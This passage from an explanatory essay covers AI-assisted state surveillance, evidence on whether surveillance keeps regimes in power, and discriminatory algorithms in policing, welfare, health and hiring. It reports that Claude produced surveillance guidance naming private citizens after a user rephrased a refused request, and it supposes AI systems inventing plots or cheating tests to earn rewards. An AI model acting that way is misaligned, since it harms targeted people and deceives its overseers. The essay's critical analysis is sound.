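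The last change is the least well documented. Pundyk and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's report does not show that any of this reconnaissance led to a physical attack. The evidence in the commercial case is also limited. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories found a brochure from S2T, the company Anthropic links to the platform. It advertised fake accounts that could infiltrate private chat groups and lead to attacks on people's devices. Anthropic saw matching software being built, but no sign that anyone had used those later stages against real targets.

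A case OpenAI disclosed gives better evidence of real effects, though AI had a smaller part in it. The Online Citizen's *OpenAI reveals Chinese influence operation targeting dissidents through ChatGPT data* (2026) reports that a Chinese law enforcement official used ChatGPT as a diary of a campaign against critics abroad. The people running the campaign impersonated US immigration officials and forged court documents. OpenAI's investigators matched diary entries to real events, including the publication of a false obituary. Forgery and impersonation of this kind were possible long before chatbots, and the main effect of using ChatGPT here was to expose the campaign.

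In these cases, Claude refused some requests to help oppressive governments but fulfilled others. It declined several of the worst requests in the Syrian operation, including help with covert interrogation. In a domestic Chinese case, it refused to write a report on suppressing dissent, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. Anthropic admits that Claude complied over many sessions in another case. Iranian users had more success asking for surveillance software than asking openly for profiles of people, perhaps because requests for code resemble ordinary programming.

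Banning an account does not always stop the surveillance, either. Mali's platform runs on the government's own machines with a different language model, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant. Klein told Axios that other operators have moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards became too much trouble. The published cases therefore come from operators who chose an American company's product and got caught. A security service that runs a downloaded model on its own computers would not appear among them.

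Pundyk and colleagues want AI companies to watch for combinations of tasks that suggest surveillance, such as monitoring social media while locating people and inferring their politics, because operators can easily avoid suspicious keywords. They also want companies to warn the communities under surveillance. Apple and Google already warn their users about attacks by governments, but an exile whom a security bureau profiles with Claude may have no account where Anthropic could send a warning. The researchers therefore suggest notifying whole communities in their own languages. By 8 November, none of the four companies they named, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, had publicly responded to the proposals.

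## Whether surveillance keeps governments in power

Police forces tend to buy surveillance technology where they expect trouble. A city with many protests may therefore have more facial recognition than a quiet one, and a simple comparison would make the technology appear to cause protests. Researchers can partly correct for this because protests are common enough to study in detail. Dictatorships fall much less often, so there is far less evidence on whether surveillance keeps them in power.

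### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of facial recognition in China by Beraja, Kao and colleagues. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 incidents of unrest (protests, demands and threats) between 2014 and 2020. They also collected 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 from a finance ministry database, and matched the suppliers against a list of 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies. These companies had 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. In one of these contracts, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

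They first tested whether unrest led the police to buy more AI by comparing each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself over time. A prefecture with about 18 more incidents of unrest in one quarter signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next, against an average of 1.7. These increases equal one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a figure varies) in unrest and about 0.20 standard deviations in purchases. Purchases rose slightly before the unrest, but most of the increase came just after it.

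Something else could still explain both the unrest and the police purchases, such as a change in the local economy that angered workers and also altered the police budget. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets but is unlikely to affect police purchases in any other way. Because weather matters most when people are ready to protest, they combined 18 weather measurements with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. They then used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest. When they used only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Bad weather can also hurt local incomes and tax revenue, but adjusting for both made no difference.

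So the main buyers were not places that already had little unrest. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This modestly supports the argument that AI lets rulers depend on fewer people.

Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder, because the police had bought most where unrest was likely to return. Beraja and colleagues again used the weather. They asked whether weather that usually brings people out had less effect in prefectures whose security agencies already had a lot of AI. In simplified form, their result is

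U = 0.92 W − 0.23 (W × A) + other terms

Here U is unrest in a quarter, W is how favourable the weather is to unrest, and A is the stock of AI that security agencies had bought by the previous quarter, all in standard deviations from the average. With an average stock of AI (A = 0), weather that is one standard deviation more favourable raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With a stock one standard deviation larger (A = 1), it raises unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, a similar increase in the combined stock halved the effect of the weather. Cameras without the AI software made no detectable difference.

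Several checks make it more likely that the AI was responsible. AI bought by schools, hospitals and banks had no such effect, so the result is not simply due to some places being better run and more open to new technology. Past unrest did not weaken the effect of the weather, and adjusting for police hiring barely changed the result.

Although the weather is random, purchases of facial recognition are not, and a police force that buys it may also recruit more informants or detain more organisers, which the study does not measure. The result is also statistically borderline, passing the usual 5 per cent test of significance in two of the four main versions and only a looser 10 per cent test in the others. Beraja and colleagues' March 2022 draft of *AI-tocracy*, which handled the weather differently, put the reduction at a half instead of a quarter, so the direction of the effect seems more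 reliable than its size.

Censorship might also distort the count of incidents. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors generally allow reports of local unrest, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. In *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* (Dizikes, 2023), Beraja says the findings suggest that the technology is "effective in chilling unrest". This summary is fair if it refers only to local unrest and facial recognition.

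### What the companies gained

The purchases also helped the companies that won the contracts. A company whose first security contract came after a quarter of above-median unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Companies that won contracts from other public bodies in the same high-unrest areas gained less.

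One likely reason is that a company working for the police may get access to street camera footage, which it can use to train systems for shops as well as police stations. Companies that won security contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large change when very few such companies exported at all.

Beraja and colleagues call the cycle that could result "AI-tocracy." Unrest leads the police to buy AI, the sales pay for better AI, and better AI makes the next protest easier to prevent. This challenges the old hope that autocracies must fall behind because they stifle innovation. But the number of software products is a poor measure of their quality, and the researchers accept that the cycle is not inevitable. An autocrat who seizes successful companies could still frighten off the people who build them.

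None of this shows that facial recognition has kept the Chinese Communist Party in power. The party governed throughout the period, so there was no change of regime to explain, and Beraja and colleagues explicitly do not credit China's stability mainly to AI. Many local protests do not threaten the national government. Some scholars whom Beraja and colleagues cite argue that news of local unrest helps Beijing by exposing problems that local officials would hide. Police who silence every complaint could leave the government worse informed.

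The data also end in 2020, before security services had today's language models. Facial recognition mainly identifies people who attend a protest, but security services can use language models to read the messages in which people decide whether to go. The effect could be larger now, though protesters may also have learned to hide their plans better.

### What happened in countries that bought surveillance AI

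Beraja, Kao and colleagues then studied governments that buy the technology from abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies were the largest exporters, with 250 deals, followed by American companies with 215. China sold other advanced technologies to autocracies and weak democracies about as readily as to mature democracies, but its surveillance AI was about 22 percentage points more likely to go to autocracies and weak democracies. American sales did not show this pattern.

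These governments, too, bought when they faced unrest. Autocracies and weak democracies were roughly 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. Purchases did not rise before the unrest, and mature democracies did not buy more during unrest.

Elections also got worse in many of the buying countries. Beraja and colleagues compared elections in 46 autocracies and weak democracies before the exports began and around the end of the period, using criteria such as whether the opposition could run without harassment and whether the media were biased. Election quality fell more in countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest.

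Writing in the Taipei Times (2024), the researchers call the purchases and the decline "the joint outcome of a regime's pursuit of greater political control", rather than blaming the technology. Two of their other findings support this reading. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, and elections seem to have worsened in those that bought American surveillance AI too, though that estimate is less certain. A ruler determined to stay in office may buy cameras and rifles and harass the opposition in the same year, in which case elections would get worse even if the cameras had no effect.

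Beraja and colleagues' comparison of later transitions to democracy comes closest to measuring whether regimes survived. Of 21 countries that had bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy. Of 23 that had bought less, five did. With only six transitions, the gap could be due to chance. If the six had been spread at random among the 44 countries, one or none would have fallen among the heavy buyers about 11 per cent of the time. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small, and they attribute any entrenchment to the whole set of tactics, not to AI alone.

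### Digital repression across dictatorships

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compares dictatorships directly, using an index that combines experts' ratings of six practices from 2000 to 2018: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media, filtering and shutting down the internet, and setting up government-controlled alternatives to social media. The index is much broader and cruder than a measure of AI surveillance, because a government can score highly just by shutting down the internet often, which takes little skill.

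The ratings can also make cause and effect appear reversed. After protesters overthrew Tunisia's president in 2011, experts gave the country a much lower score for that year, which could make it look as if low repression had led to the protests. To avoid this, Frantz and colleagues used each country's score from the year before. They also focused on changes within each dictatorship and adjusted for its technical capacity, its population and how long its leader had been in power.

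They found that more digital repression went with a lower risk of protest, but also with more torture and imprisonment. This counts against the hope that governments will hurt fewer people if they can watch them more closely. It also makes the effect on protest harder to interpret, because imprisonment deters people from protesting too.

In Cambodia, the government faced growing protests after a fraudulent election in 2013. It blocked Facebook for a time, closed internet cafes in one province and set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor critics online. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also used brute force, so the figures cannot show how much the monitoring contributed.

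The result for survival was weaker. Dictatorships that used more digital repression tended to last longer, but the link was small and not statistically significant, so it might be due to chance.

According to figures from the same three researchers in Democracy Digest, the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, but has lasted nearly 25 years since. Digital tools are only one possible cause of this increase. Coups brought down about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000 but only 9 per cent of those that fell from 2001 to 2017, and it is not obvious that monitoring social media caused that decline. The average age of dictatorships also rises when fewer new ones begin, even if existing ones are no more secure.

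Surveillance might help rulers in ways that a count of protests would miss. Yoo and Moon (2025) point out in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* that people inside the regime, not crowds, remove most authoritarian leaders. This is consistent with the decline in coups, because a party can replace its leader and keep governing. Cameras in public squares do little against insiders, the threat many leaders have most reason to fear, but software that reads officials' messages might do more.

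Surveillance may also help a government stay in power by saving it money. The review article *How Authoritarianism Transforms* cites research by Xu Xu, which found that digital surveillance makes repression more targeted and so reduces how much a dictator must spend to buy support. A ruler who cannot tell opponents from everyone else may have to pay a whole region to keep it quiet. If surveillance identifies the opponents, he can jail them and stop paying the region.

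The number of protests is also a poor measure of opposition. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) describes a game-theory model in which governments repress people before they can organise, and opponents plan with that in mind. A year with few protests could therefore mean that people have given up, or that they are waiting for a better moment.

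Digital repression can also backfire. Myanmar's army repeatedly cut internet access and blocked Facebook after its coup in February 2021. According to Fulcrum's *When Digital Repression Backfires*, these restrictions increased hostility to the army and pushed its opponents towards encrypted apps and satellite internet. Four years into the civil war, the blackouts had not given the army control. Their failure is weak evidence that surveillance doesn't keep governments in power, because a government that switches off the internet also loses messages it could have read.

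### Why AI may mislead autocrats

Surveillance is most useful to rulers if it shows them what is really going on, which dictators have always found hard to learn. Frantz and colleagues explain that repression makes people less willing to say what they think. Suppose 30 in every 100 people oppose the government and 20 of them say so online, but after a wave of arrests only one still does. An AI system that reads every post would show opposition falling from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, although 30 per cent of people still opposed the government.

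Such silence can end suddenly. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu had one of the most feared secret police forces in Europe. In December 1989 he called a mass rally in Bucharest to show how much support he had. The crowd began to jeer, and he fled the next day.

AI might be able to infer opinions that people keep to themselves, using what they buy, read or watch. But it would have to be trained on examples of people whose real opinions are known. The police mostly know the opponents they have already caught, so the system may become good at finding similar people but miss those who hide their views well.

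Rulers can partly solve this by letting people complain about some things. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* mentions work by Seva Gunitsky on how social media can give autocrats more accurate information about their people. This works only while people feel safe enough to post. Even with better AI, a government that wants to deter protest has to let people know it is watching, which makes them less willing to share honest opinions.

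Officials may deceive a ruler as well. A governor whose promotion depends on growth or public order has a reason to overstate growth and underreport protests. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state then took grain that villages needed, and tens of millions of people died in the famine. An AI system that planned grain deliveries from the same reports would have made the same mistake faster.

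On the other hand, AI could help a ruler check what officials say. Frantz and colleagues cite research showing that the Chinese government often leaves posts about local corruption uncensored so that it can monitor local officials. A language model could compare millions of such posts with the officials' reports. Whether AI eases or worsens this problem probably depends on whether the ruler has any source of information officials do not control. None of the studies described here measures this.

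Censorship creates a similar problem in language models, because the training text lacks whatever censors have deleted. Suppose unpaid wages led to protests in 100 towns, and censors removed the reports from 80 of them. A minister who consulted a model trained on the remaining text might get the answer that unpaid wages seldom cause protests. Developers may also train the model to avoid forbidden subjects, which are often those a security service most needs to understand.

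This is probably the easiest of these problems to get round. A government can censor the public's model and keep an uncensored one for itself, much as Chinese officials have long received internal news reports that the public never sees. The Chinese security bureau that had Claude write its daily briefings on dissidents abroad was already using a model trained outside China. Someone would still have to be willing to ask the uncensored model awkward questions and pass on the answers.

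Finally, AI might escape a ruler's control. *Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to this as democracies are. In its account, governments gradually build AI into surveillance and other basic functions because they expect it to bring efficiency and growth. The systems then become harder to withdraw, even if nobody can hold them to account any longer. The argument, by a legal scholar, is theoretical and includes no case of an authoritarian state losing control of its surveillance systems.

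The incidents of 2026 suggest that AI surveillance could also fail in a less dramatic way. If a ministry rewarded an AI system for every plot it uncovered, the system might learn to invent plots, just as an AI agent can learn to cheat on the tests that grade its work. A ruler who replaced dishonest officials with such a system would be no better informed.

### Protest and survival as separate outcomes

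The evidence that surveillance reduces protest is fairly good. The Chinese study better accounts for the fact that unrest itself leads police to buy AI, but it covers only one country. The comparison of dictatorships covers many countries but cannot separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of prisons. Because the studies have different weaknesses, their agreement strengthens the evidence. In China the reduction was moderate, and people in well-equipped prefectures still protested. Neither study tests whether the same would happen in a democracy, where protesters can turn to courts and elections.

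For the survival of regimes, the evidence is much weaker, and simple arithmetic helps explain why. Frantz and colleagues found that protests brought down 23 per cent of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017. Suppose a dictatorship has a 4 per cent chance of falling each year, so that it lasts 25 years on average. If surveillance prevented half of the falls caused by protest and none of the others, the yearly chance would be

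4% × (1 − 0.23 ÷ 2) ≈ 3.5%

and the dictatorship would last about 28 years on average. Elections removed as many dictatorships as protests did, often during mass protests. If surveillance also prevented half of those falls, the average would rise to about 32 years.

Even a gain of three years would matter to the people living under the regime, but researchers would struggle to detect it. Among 80 dictatorships studied for 17 years, a 4 per cent yearly risk of falling would produce about 54 falls, and a 3.5 per cent risk about 48. Chance alone could easily move either total by seven. A small, statistically insignificant link is therefore about what researchers should expect whether surveillance adds three years to a dictatorship or none. If surveillance had prevented half of all falls, including those due to coups, researchers would probably have detected the effect, at least in data from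 before security services had language models.

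## What discriminatory AI has done so far

Unlike surveillance, which mostly threatens people who oppose a government, discriminatory AI can harm people who have never opposed anyone. If the harm leaves them without the money, time or legal standing to object, it could help entrench whoever is already in charge.

AI discriminates for four main reasons, which often combine:

1. Unrepresentative data: developers train a system on too few examples of a group, and it makes more mistakes about that group.
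2. A poor stand-in: the system predicts something easy to measure in place of the thing that matters.
3. Copied decisions: the system learns from past human judgements as if they were facts.
4. Deliberate targeting: someone wants the system to single a group out.

### Unequal errors in facial recognition

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. They misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80 and 86 per cent of two standard photo collections that researchers used to measure progress, so a developer who relied on those collections could easily overlook a program's poor performance on darker faces. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them, so the study does not show how often police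 software would pick out the wrong person.

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a report by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, evaluated the software that police use to compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with pictures of people they have arrested. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and ran the photographs against about 180,000 custody pictures. In 3,914 of the searches, the database contained no picture of the volunteer, so any match had to be wrong. The software scores how similar two faces are, and the results depend on the score required for a match.

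| Threshold | Right person found, when in the database | False matches, white women | False matches, Black men | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

The strictest setting removed the false matches, but the software then missed 8 per cent of the people it should have found. The miss rate still differed by group, at 13 per cent for Black volunteers and 2 per cent for Asian volunteers.

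A false match in this kind of search harms someone in the database, not the person in the submitted photograph. The police may treat that someone, who is usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the photograph, as a suspect. The laboratory adds that the choice of whom to search for can affect who appears in the results more than the software's bias does.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. Nobody has published how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from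 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the rate of correct matches by only 7 percentage points, but its photographs were much clearer than most security camera footage.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias in police facial recognition searches more than a year after the police did. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match, and that it has bought a replacement algorithm that can run without significant differences between demographic groups. By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches. But forces run about 25,000 a month, and it is not known how many people the police have questioned by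 mistake.

By March 2026, face recognition had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. The software had matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and the police arrested him without other evidence. Careless policing can harm anyone, including a white woman from Tennessee who spent almost six months in jail after a false match tied her to a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills. Her lawsuit alleges that the police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

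More varied training photographs would probably reduce the gaps without closing them. *FRTE Demographics*, a page by the US standards agency NIST, lists under-representation in training data as one possible cause of unequal false matches. Software from East Asia tends to do better on East Asian faces, and Western software on white ones, which suggests that the data matter. But the Federation of American Scientists finds the research divided on how much of the gap training data explain. One research team built a collection with equal numbers of pictures from four ethnic groups, but other researchers found that its Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame.

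Among the ten best face recognition systems that NIST had tested by March 2025, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, but the chief scientist of one leading company puts the racial gap in practice at about 1.5 times. The gap has persisted even as accuracy improved over the years, and *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that it remained in September 2026.

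### What a tenfold difference means

Suppose a live facial recognition van scans 10,000 innocent people from each of two groups. The false positive rate is 0.1 per cent for the first group and 1 per cent for the second:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false alerts

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false alerts

Both rates sound low, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the system as at least 99 per cent accurate for everyone. But if ten wanted people from each group also walk past and the software recognises them all, half of the alerts are correct in the first group and only one in eleven in the second. An officer who has learned to trust the alerts while working among the first group will stop ten innocent people for every wanted person in the second.

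Real systems can be much more accurate than this. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reports that London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, and a false positive rate of 0.0003 per cent. At that rate, scanning the 20,000 innocent people in the example would probably produce no false alerts. But accuracy encourages wider use. If the error rate halves while the police scan four times as many people, the number of innocent people they stop doubles.

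### Predicting cost instead of need

American hospitals run programmes that give very ill patients extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so many hospitals use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one such piece of software gave to 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients of a large academic hospital, along with their medical records. Patients in the top 3 per cent of scores qualified automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. Correcting this disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

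The program forecast patients' costs well. Its developers had assumed that the patients who would cost the most next year were those who needed the most care. But Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on other patients who are equally ill. Suppose two patients have four illnesses each, and the system spends $2,000 per illness on one and $1,500 on the other. A perfect forecast would be $8,000 for the first and $6,000 for the second, so the second would rank lower on the list. Better data or a more powerful model would not fix this, because it would only predict costs more accurately.

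An AI agent that cheats on its tests has a similar fault, because its developers also rewarded what they could measure instead of what they wanted. But people never lost control of the hospital's program, and the remedy was to choose a better target. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that the researchers were working with the developer to fix it.

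### Learning from past investigations

Fraud detection has a different problem, because the only known cases are the ones somebody caught. Rotterdam used a model built by the consulting firm Accenture to give a risk score to everyone on welfare, about 30,000 people a year. According to an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, its training data came from people the city had previously investigated.

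Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city designed and later abandoned a model called Smart Check. The model scored welfare applications on 15 features. It did not use sex, ethnicity or nationality, but its designers knew that some of the features might act as proxies for them. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives postcode as an example of a neutral-looking feature that may track ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

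The city first ran the model on old applications and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers' prejudices cannot fully explain this, because the city's check of their record suggested that they were slightly less likely to investigate foreigners wrongly. The choice of training cases may have contributed. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of recipients.

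To correct the bias, the city gave more weight in training to Western applicants who deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who did not, and less weight to the other examples. The corrected model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But when the city used it on real applications from June to August 2023, the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than foreigners to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The city shelved it in November 2023.

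Amsterdam had help from consultants and academics, and used an unusually transparent type of model. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Few cities will try as hard. Amsterdam discovered its failure because experts rechecked the model's choices.

Without such checks, a system can produce the evidence that seems to justify it. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of drug dealing. Police used to patrol the first one more, so their records show 60 offences there and 40 in the second. A program sends 80 of next year's 100 patrols to the district with more recorded offences. If each patrol records one offence, the new figures are 80 and 20. The forecast looks right and the gap in recorded offences has tripled, although nobody in either district has changed their behaviour.

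A gentler rule that divided patrols in proportion to the records would keep the split at 60 to 40 indefinitely, which is still wrong. The police could detect the error by assigning some patrols at random, or by using crimes that victims report, which depend less on where officers look. A welfare office has the same problem if it investigates only the claimants its model flags and then trains the next model on the results.

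### Why a model can be fair and unfair at once

Amsterdam's first model was biased against foreigners by one measure and against the Dutch by another. It flagged 44 per cent of innocent non-Dutch applicants for investigation, compared with 26 per cent of innocent Dutch ones. But among the applicants it flagged, 40 per cent of the Dutch were innocent, compared with 33 per cent of the non-Dutch.

Both measures are reasonable. The first, the false positive rate, matters most to an honest applicant who wants to know the chance of being accused. The second, the false discovery rate, is the share of flagged people who are innocent. It matters to an investigator because, if it differs between groups, a flag is stronger evidence of guilt for one group than for another.

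A simple calculation shows why the two usually conflict. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group whose applications really contain errors. Let T be the share of those people whom the model flags, and F the false positive rate. Then

false discovery rate = F(1 − p) ÷ [F(1 − p) + Tp]

If two groups have the same F and T but different base rates, their false discovery rates must differ. In the invented example below, 10 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B have errors in their applications, and the model catches 80 per cent of those errors in each group.

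| | Group A | Group B, with A's false positive rate | Group B, with A's false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with errors | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Rightly flagged | 80 | 240 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 70 | 270 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 39% |
| False discovery rate | 53% | 23% | 53% |

To make a flag equally reliable for both groups, the office would have to accuse innocent members of group B almost four times as often as innocent members of group A. It could equalise both reliability and false positive rates by catching far fewer of the real errors in group B, but it would then treat the guilty unequally. Even with equal false positive rates, the model flags 310 people in group B and only 170 in group A, so it fails another common test, which requires flagging equal shares of both groups. The conflict would disappear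 altogether only if the groups had equal base rates or the model made no mistakes.

A more accurate model can narrow several gaps between groups at once, so Lighthouse Reports is slightly too pessimistic when it compares reducing bias to whack-a-mole, in which less bias by one definition always means more by another. But someone still has to decide which remaining gap to accept. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation can be traumatic. Its correction for nationality then worsened the bias against full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people.

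The base rates may also be wrong. In the patrol example, an analyst would conclude that the first district had four times as much drug dealing as the second, and might use this to defend unequal treatment. Arguments about fairness criteria are of little use until somebody has checked how the authorities counted the offences.

### Nationality and ethnicity as targets

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to look for incorrect and possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims. Unlike Amsterdam's model, which left out nationality, the algorithm treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) calls this racial profiling and urges governments to stop using nationality and ethnicity to score people for risk of crime or fraud.

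The wider Dutch scandal harmed tens of thousands of people. Heikkilä's Politico article describes Chermaine Leysner, a mother who spent nine years contesting a tax bill. She became depressed, separated from her children's father and at times had to send her son to school with a hole in his shoe. An algorithm of this kind only selects people to check, so officials bear much of the blame for what followed. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

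The tax authority singled out foreigners to find fraud, whereas in Xinjiang the purpose is to find members of an ethnic group. Sania and colleagues, citing earlier investigations, report that several "Uyghur detection" algorithms work with the cameras that feed the region's policing platform. Such an algorithm needs only photographs labeled by ethnicity, much as the programs in *Gender Shades* needed photographs labeled by sex. Sania and colleagues also found that the platform used simple rules, rather than machine-learning forecasts of who was dangerous, to determine whom to detain.

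Greater accuracy would make this worse. Suppose cameras in a city elsewhere in China scan 100,000 people, of whom 500 are Uyghurs. A poor detector that recognises 80 per cent of the Uyghurs and mislabels 5 per cent of everyone else produces 400 correct alerts and 4,975 false ones, too many for a small police station to follow up. A much better detector, with rates of 99 and 0.1 per cent, produces 495 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Few other people are flagged, and the list is short enough for the police to visit every Uyghur on it. Most fairness measures count errors, so the second detector would score better on them.

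Adding more photographs of a minority to the training data, the usual remedy for unrepresentative data, protects its members from wrongful arrest but also makes them easier to track. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, concludes that the technology is too dangerous for the police whether or not it is accurate. That is a strong conclusion to draw about every use, since the police in New Delhi have used facial recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children as well as on protesters. Still, an audit that measures only errors is not enough to decide whether a system should exist.

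### Whether discrimination entrenches power

So far, discriminatory AI looks more like a result of unaccountable power than a way of gaining it. The Communist Party governed Xinjiang for decades before it had any detection algorithms, and the targeting could continue because no court, newspaper or opposition party there was free to stop it. Where such institutions work, they have ended or changed several of these systems. Journalists and a public outcry helped bring down a Dutch government. American regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition in its shops, after false matches led staff to confront customers and search an 11-year-old girl.

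These successes probably make the situation look better than it is, since a biased system that nobody examines never becomes a case. Amsterdam handed over its documents immediately, but Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. Rotterdam admitted that it had never run code designed to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Of the six systems that Sania and colleagues traced, officials had formally dismantled only Smart Check. An Israeli military system may also be out of use, and the other four were expanding.

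Corrections can also be short-lived. British police kept their stricter threshold for about a month. In May 2026, more than five years after the Dutch government fell, NL Times reported that a commission was urging a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

The argument that exclusion leads to entrenchment starts with people like Leysner, who work all hours to pay off a wrongful debt and have little time left for a campaign or a lawsuit. Foreigners, whom the Dutch algorithm scored as riskier, cannot vote in the country's parliamentary elections, so politicians had less reason to listen to them. But even 50,000 victims would be less than 0.5 per cent of the Dutch electorate. Losses on that scale can entrench a social order by keeping a disadvantaged group at the bottom, though they are too small to keep a national government in office.

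Discriminatory hiring software could exclude far more people from work if many employers used it. *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias* (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's hiring platform, and every application failed. He sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's tools for scoring and ranking applicants discriminate. In May 2025 a federal court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim. *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a lenient legal standard to win that ruling.

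In June 2026 the judge let claims under California law proceed (People of Color in Tech, *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed*, 2026). Workday had argued that the law did not cover its screening of applicants outside California for jobs elsewhere, but the judge held that the company could be liable for what it did at its California headquarters. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. Workday told the court that about 1.1 billion applications had failed in its system over the relevant period (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). That figure shows the platform's reach but is little evidence of bias, because most applications for most jobs fail.

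Shared software matters because it can remove an applicant's second chance. If 100 employers judged someone independently and each gave them a 5 per cent chance of an interview, the chance that all of them would refuse is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or less than 1 per cent. If all 100 relied on one score, a single error could produce 100 refusals. The lawsuit has not established that Workday's tools have this effect. If some hiring system did, though, a whole group could lose income, and with it the means to hire lawyers, join unions or fund candidates, without any government having planned it.

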